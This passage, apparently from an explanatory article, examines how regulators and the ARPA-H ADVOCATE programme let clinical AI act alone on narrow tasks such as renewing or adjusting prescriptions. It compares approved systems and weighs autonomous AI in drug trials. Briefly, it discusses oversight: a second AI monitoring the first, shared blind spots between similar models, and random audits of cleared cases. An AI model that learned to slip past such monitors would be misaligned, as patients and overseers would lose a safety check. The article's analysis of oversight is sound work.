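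Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not let AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. Doctronic's agreement similarly lets the AI approve a renewal but requires it to pass doubtful cases to a physician.

The World Medical Association, which publishes the Declaration of Helsinki, revised its statement on AI in October 2025. The statement calls for a physician in the loop and treats AI as an aid to medical judgement rather than a replacement for it. Like the College of Physicians' position, it gives doctors a role without specifying how well AI would have to perform for that role to end. Both organisations represent doctors, who have a professional interest in whether AI may act without them, much as Doctronic has a commercial interest.

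### A federal programme for heart disease

The most ambitious American plan for autonomous clinical AI is ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme run by ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds high-risk health research. It opened in January 2026 and, according to the American Hospital Association (2026), is meant to advance the White House's AI action plan. In September the agency chose three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, to build AI systems that look after people with heart failure between appointments.

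In its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), ARPA-H asked for AI that can change existing prescriptions by itself, not just renew them, for conditions such as high blood pressure and heart failure. A clinician would first "prescribe" the AI to the patient, and the AI would call in the clinical team when necessary. The companies developing these systems must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts, so probably by the autumn of 2028. As of December 2026, none of the systems has permission to treat patients alone.

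Heart failure shows why the idea is both attractive and risky. Patients need four kinds of drug, which doctors introduce and increase over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. In *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), Atman Health cites registries in which only about 1 per cent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four. Its chief medical officer warns that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department.

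Atman uses a language model to talk to patients and read records, but makes clinical decisions by applying more than 9,000 written criteria. An ethics board can read these criteria in advance, but the decisions also depend on the model correctly interpreting what patients say. If a patient mentions feeling faint and the model fails to record it, Atman may apply its criteria correctly and still raise a dose that should have stayed the same.

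For ADVOCATE, Stanford University is also building a second AI that would continuously monitor the first and detect unsafe recommendations. It could work at night and across thousands of patients, which no physician could do. But two systems built on similar models may miss the same errors, so the supervising AI needs its own test with planted errors, as a human reviewer does. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently.

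Of these projects, ADVOCATE comes closest to testing whether patients do better with the AI. Large planned studies in health systems will compare the AI's effect with that of usual care in people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. Usual care is a lower standard than care from an attentive cardiologist, but it is what most of these patients get, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

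### What regulators ask for instead of superiority

| System | What it may decide alone | What it was compared with | Standard it had to meet | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether an adult with diabetes needs an eye specialist | Expert graders with better images | More than 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | The developer |
| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray is normal | Radiologists' readings | Safety and performance for this use | A responsible practitioner, and the maker if the product is defective |
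| Doctronic | After the first phase, that a patient may continue a drug | The company's physicians | Agreement with physicians, with no pass mark in the agreement | Unsettled between physician and company |
| Nolla Health | After the first stage, which skin treatment to give for milder acne | Two independent physicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | The physician of record and the insured company |

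Regulators required each of these systems to be good enough at one narrow task in which most mistakes do limited harm, and to pass difficult cases to a person. They did not require any of them to show better judgement than doctors. Much of the justification for allowing these systems was better access to care, whereas the argument of Emanuel and colleagues relies on AI being better than doctors.

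A specialist sees the patients whom LumineticsCore refers, a radiologist reads the X-rays that ChestLink does not clear, and a physician handles the renewals that Doctronic's AI won't approve. The AI acts alone when it finds no problem, which is when a mistake is least likely to be noticed. Checking only the referred cases would reveal false alarms but not missed disease, so someone has to re-examine a random sample of the patients whom the AI cleared, as Utah plans to do in its later phases.

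### How much carries over to research?

The simplest way to use an authorised system in research is for its authorised purpose. A diabetes drug trial could use LumineticsCore to check adults for undiagnosed eye disease before they enrol. The trial would need another way to measure whether the drug slows eye disease, because LumineticsCore does not report small changes in severity.

The case for letting AI adjust or continue treatment is weaker in a drug trial than in Utah, which chose familiar drugs that patients were already taking. A trial drug has no such track record, and continuing treatment keeps someone on an experimental product. The argument that AI improves access to care is also much weaker, because a trial needs a qualified investigator anyway.

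Participants accept some risk so that others may benefit from what researchers learn. When a study tests an AI, letting it act alone can produce that knowledge, and a board can weigh the knowledge against the added risk. But if a trial of a blood-pressure drug uses AI only as a study tool, removing the doctor teaches researchers nothing about the drug and mainly saves the sponsor money. A board should therefore tolerate less added risk from an autonomous study tool than from an autonomous AI that is being tested, even if both run on the same software.

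A trial could also have an ethics board's approval and a comparison group. The agreement for Utah's pilot provides for neither, though it does provide for patients' consent, monthly reports and physician review. Ethics boards could adopt Nolla's rule that one severe adverse event restores full human review. In a trial of sick people, an independent physician would then need to judge quickly whether the AI could have contributed to the event, because otherwise an unrelated heart attack would end the test.
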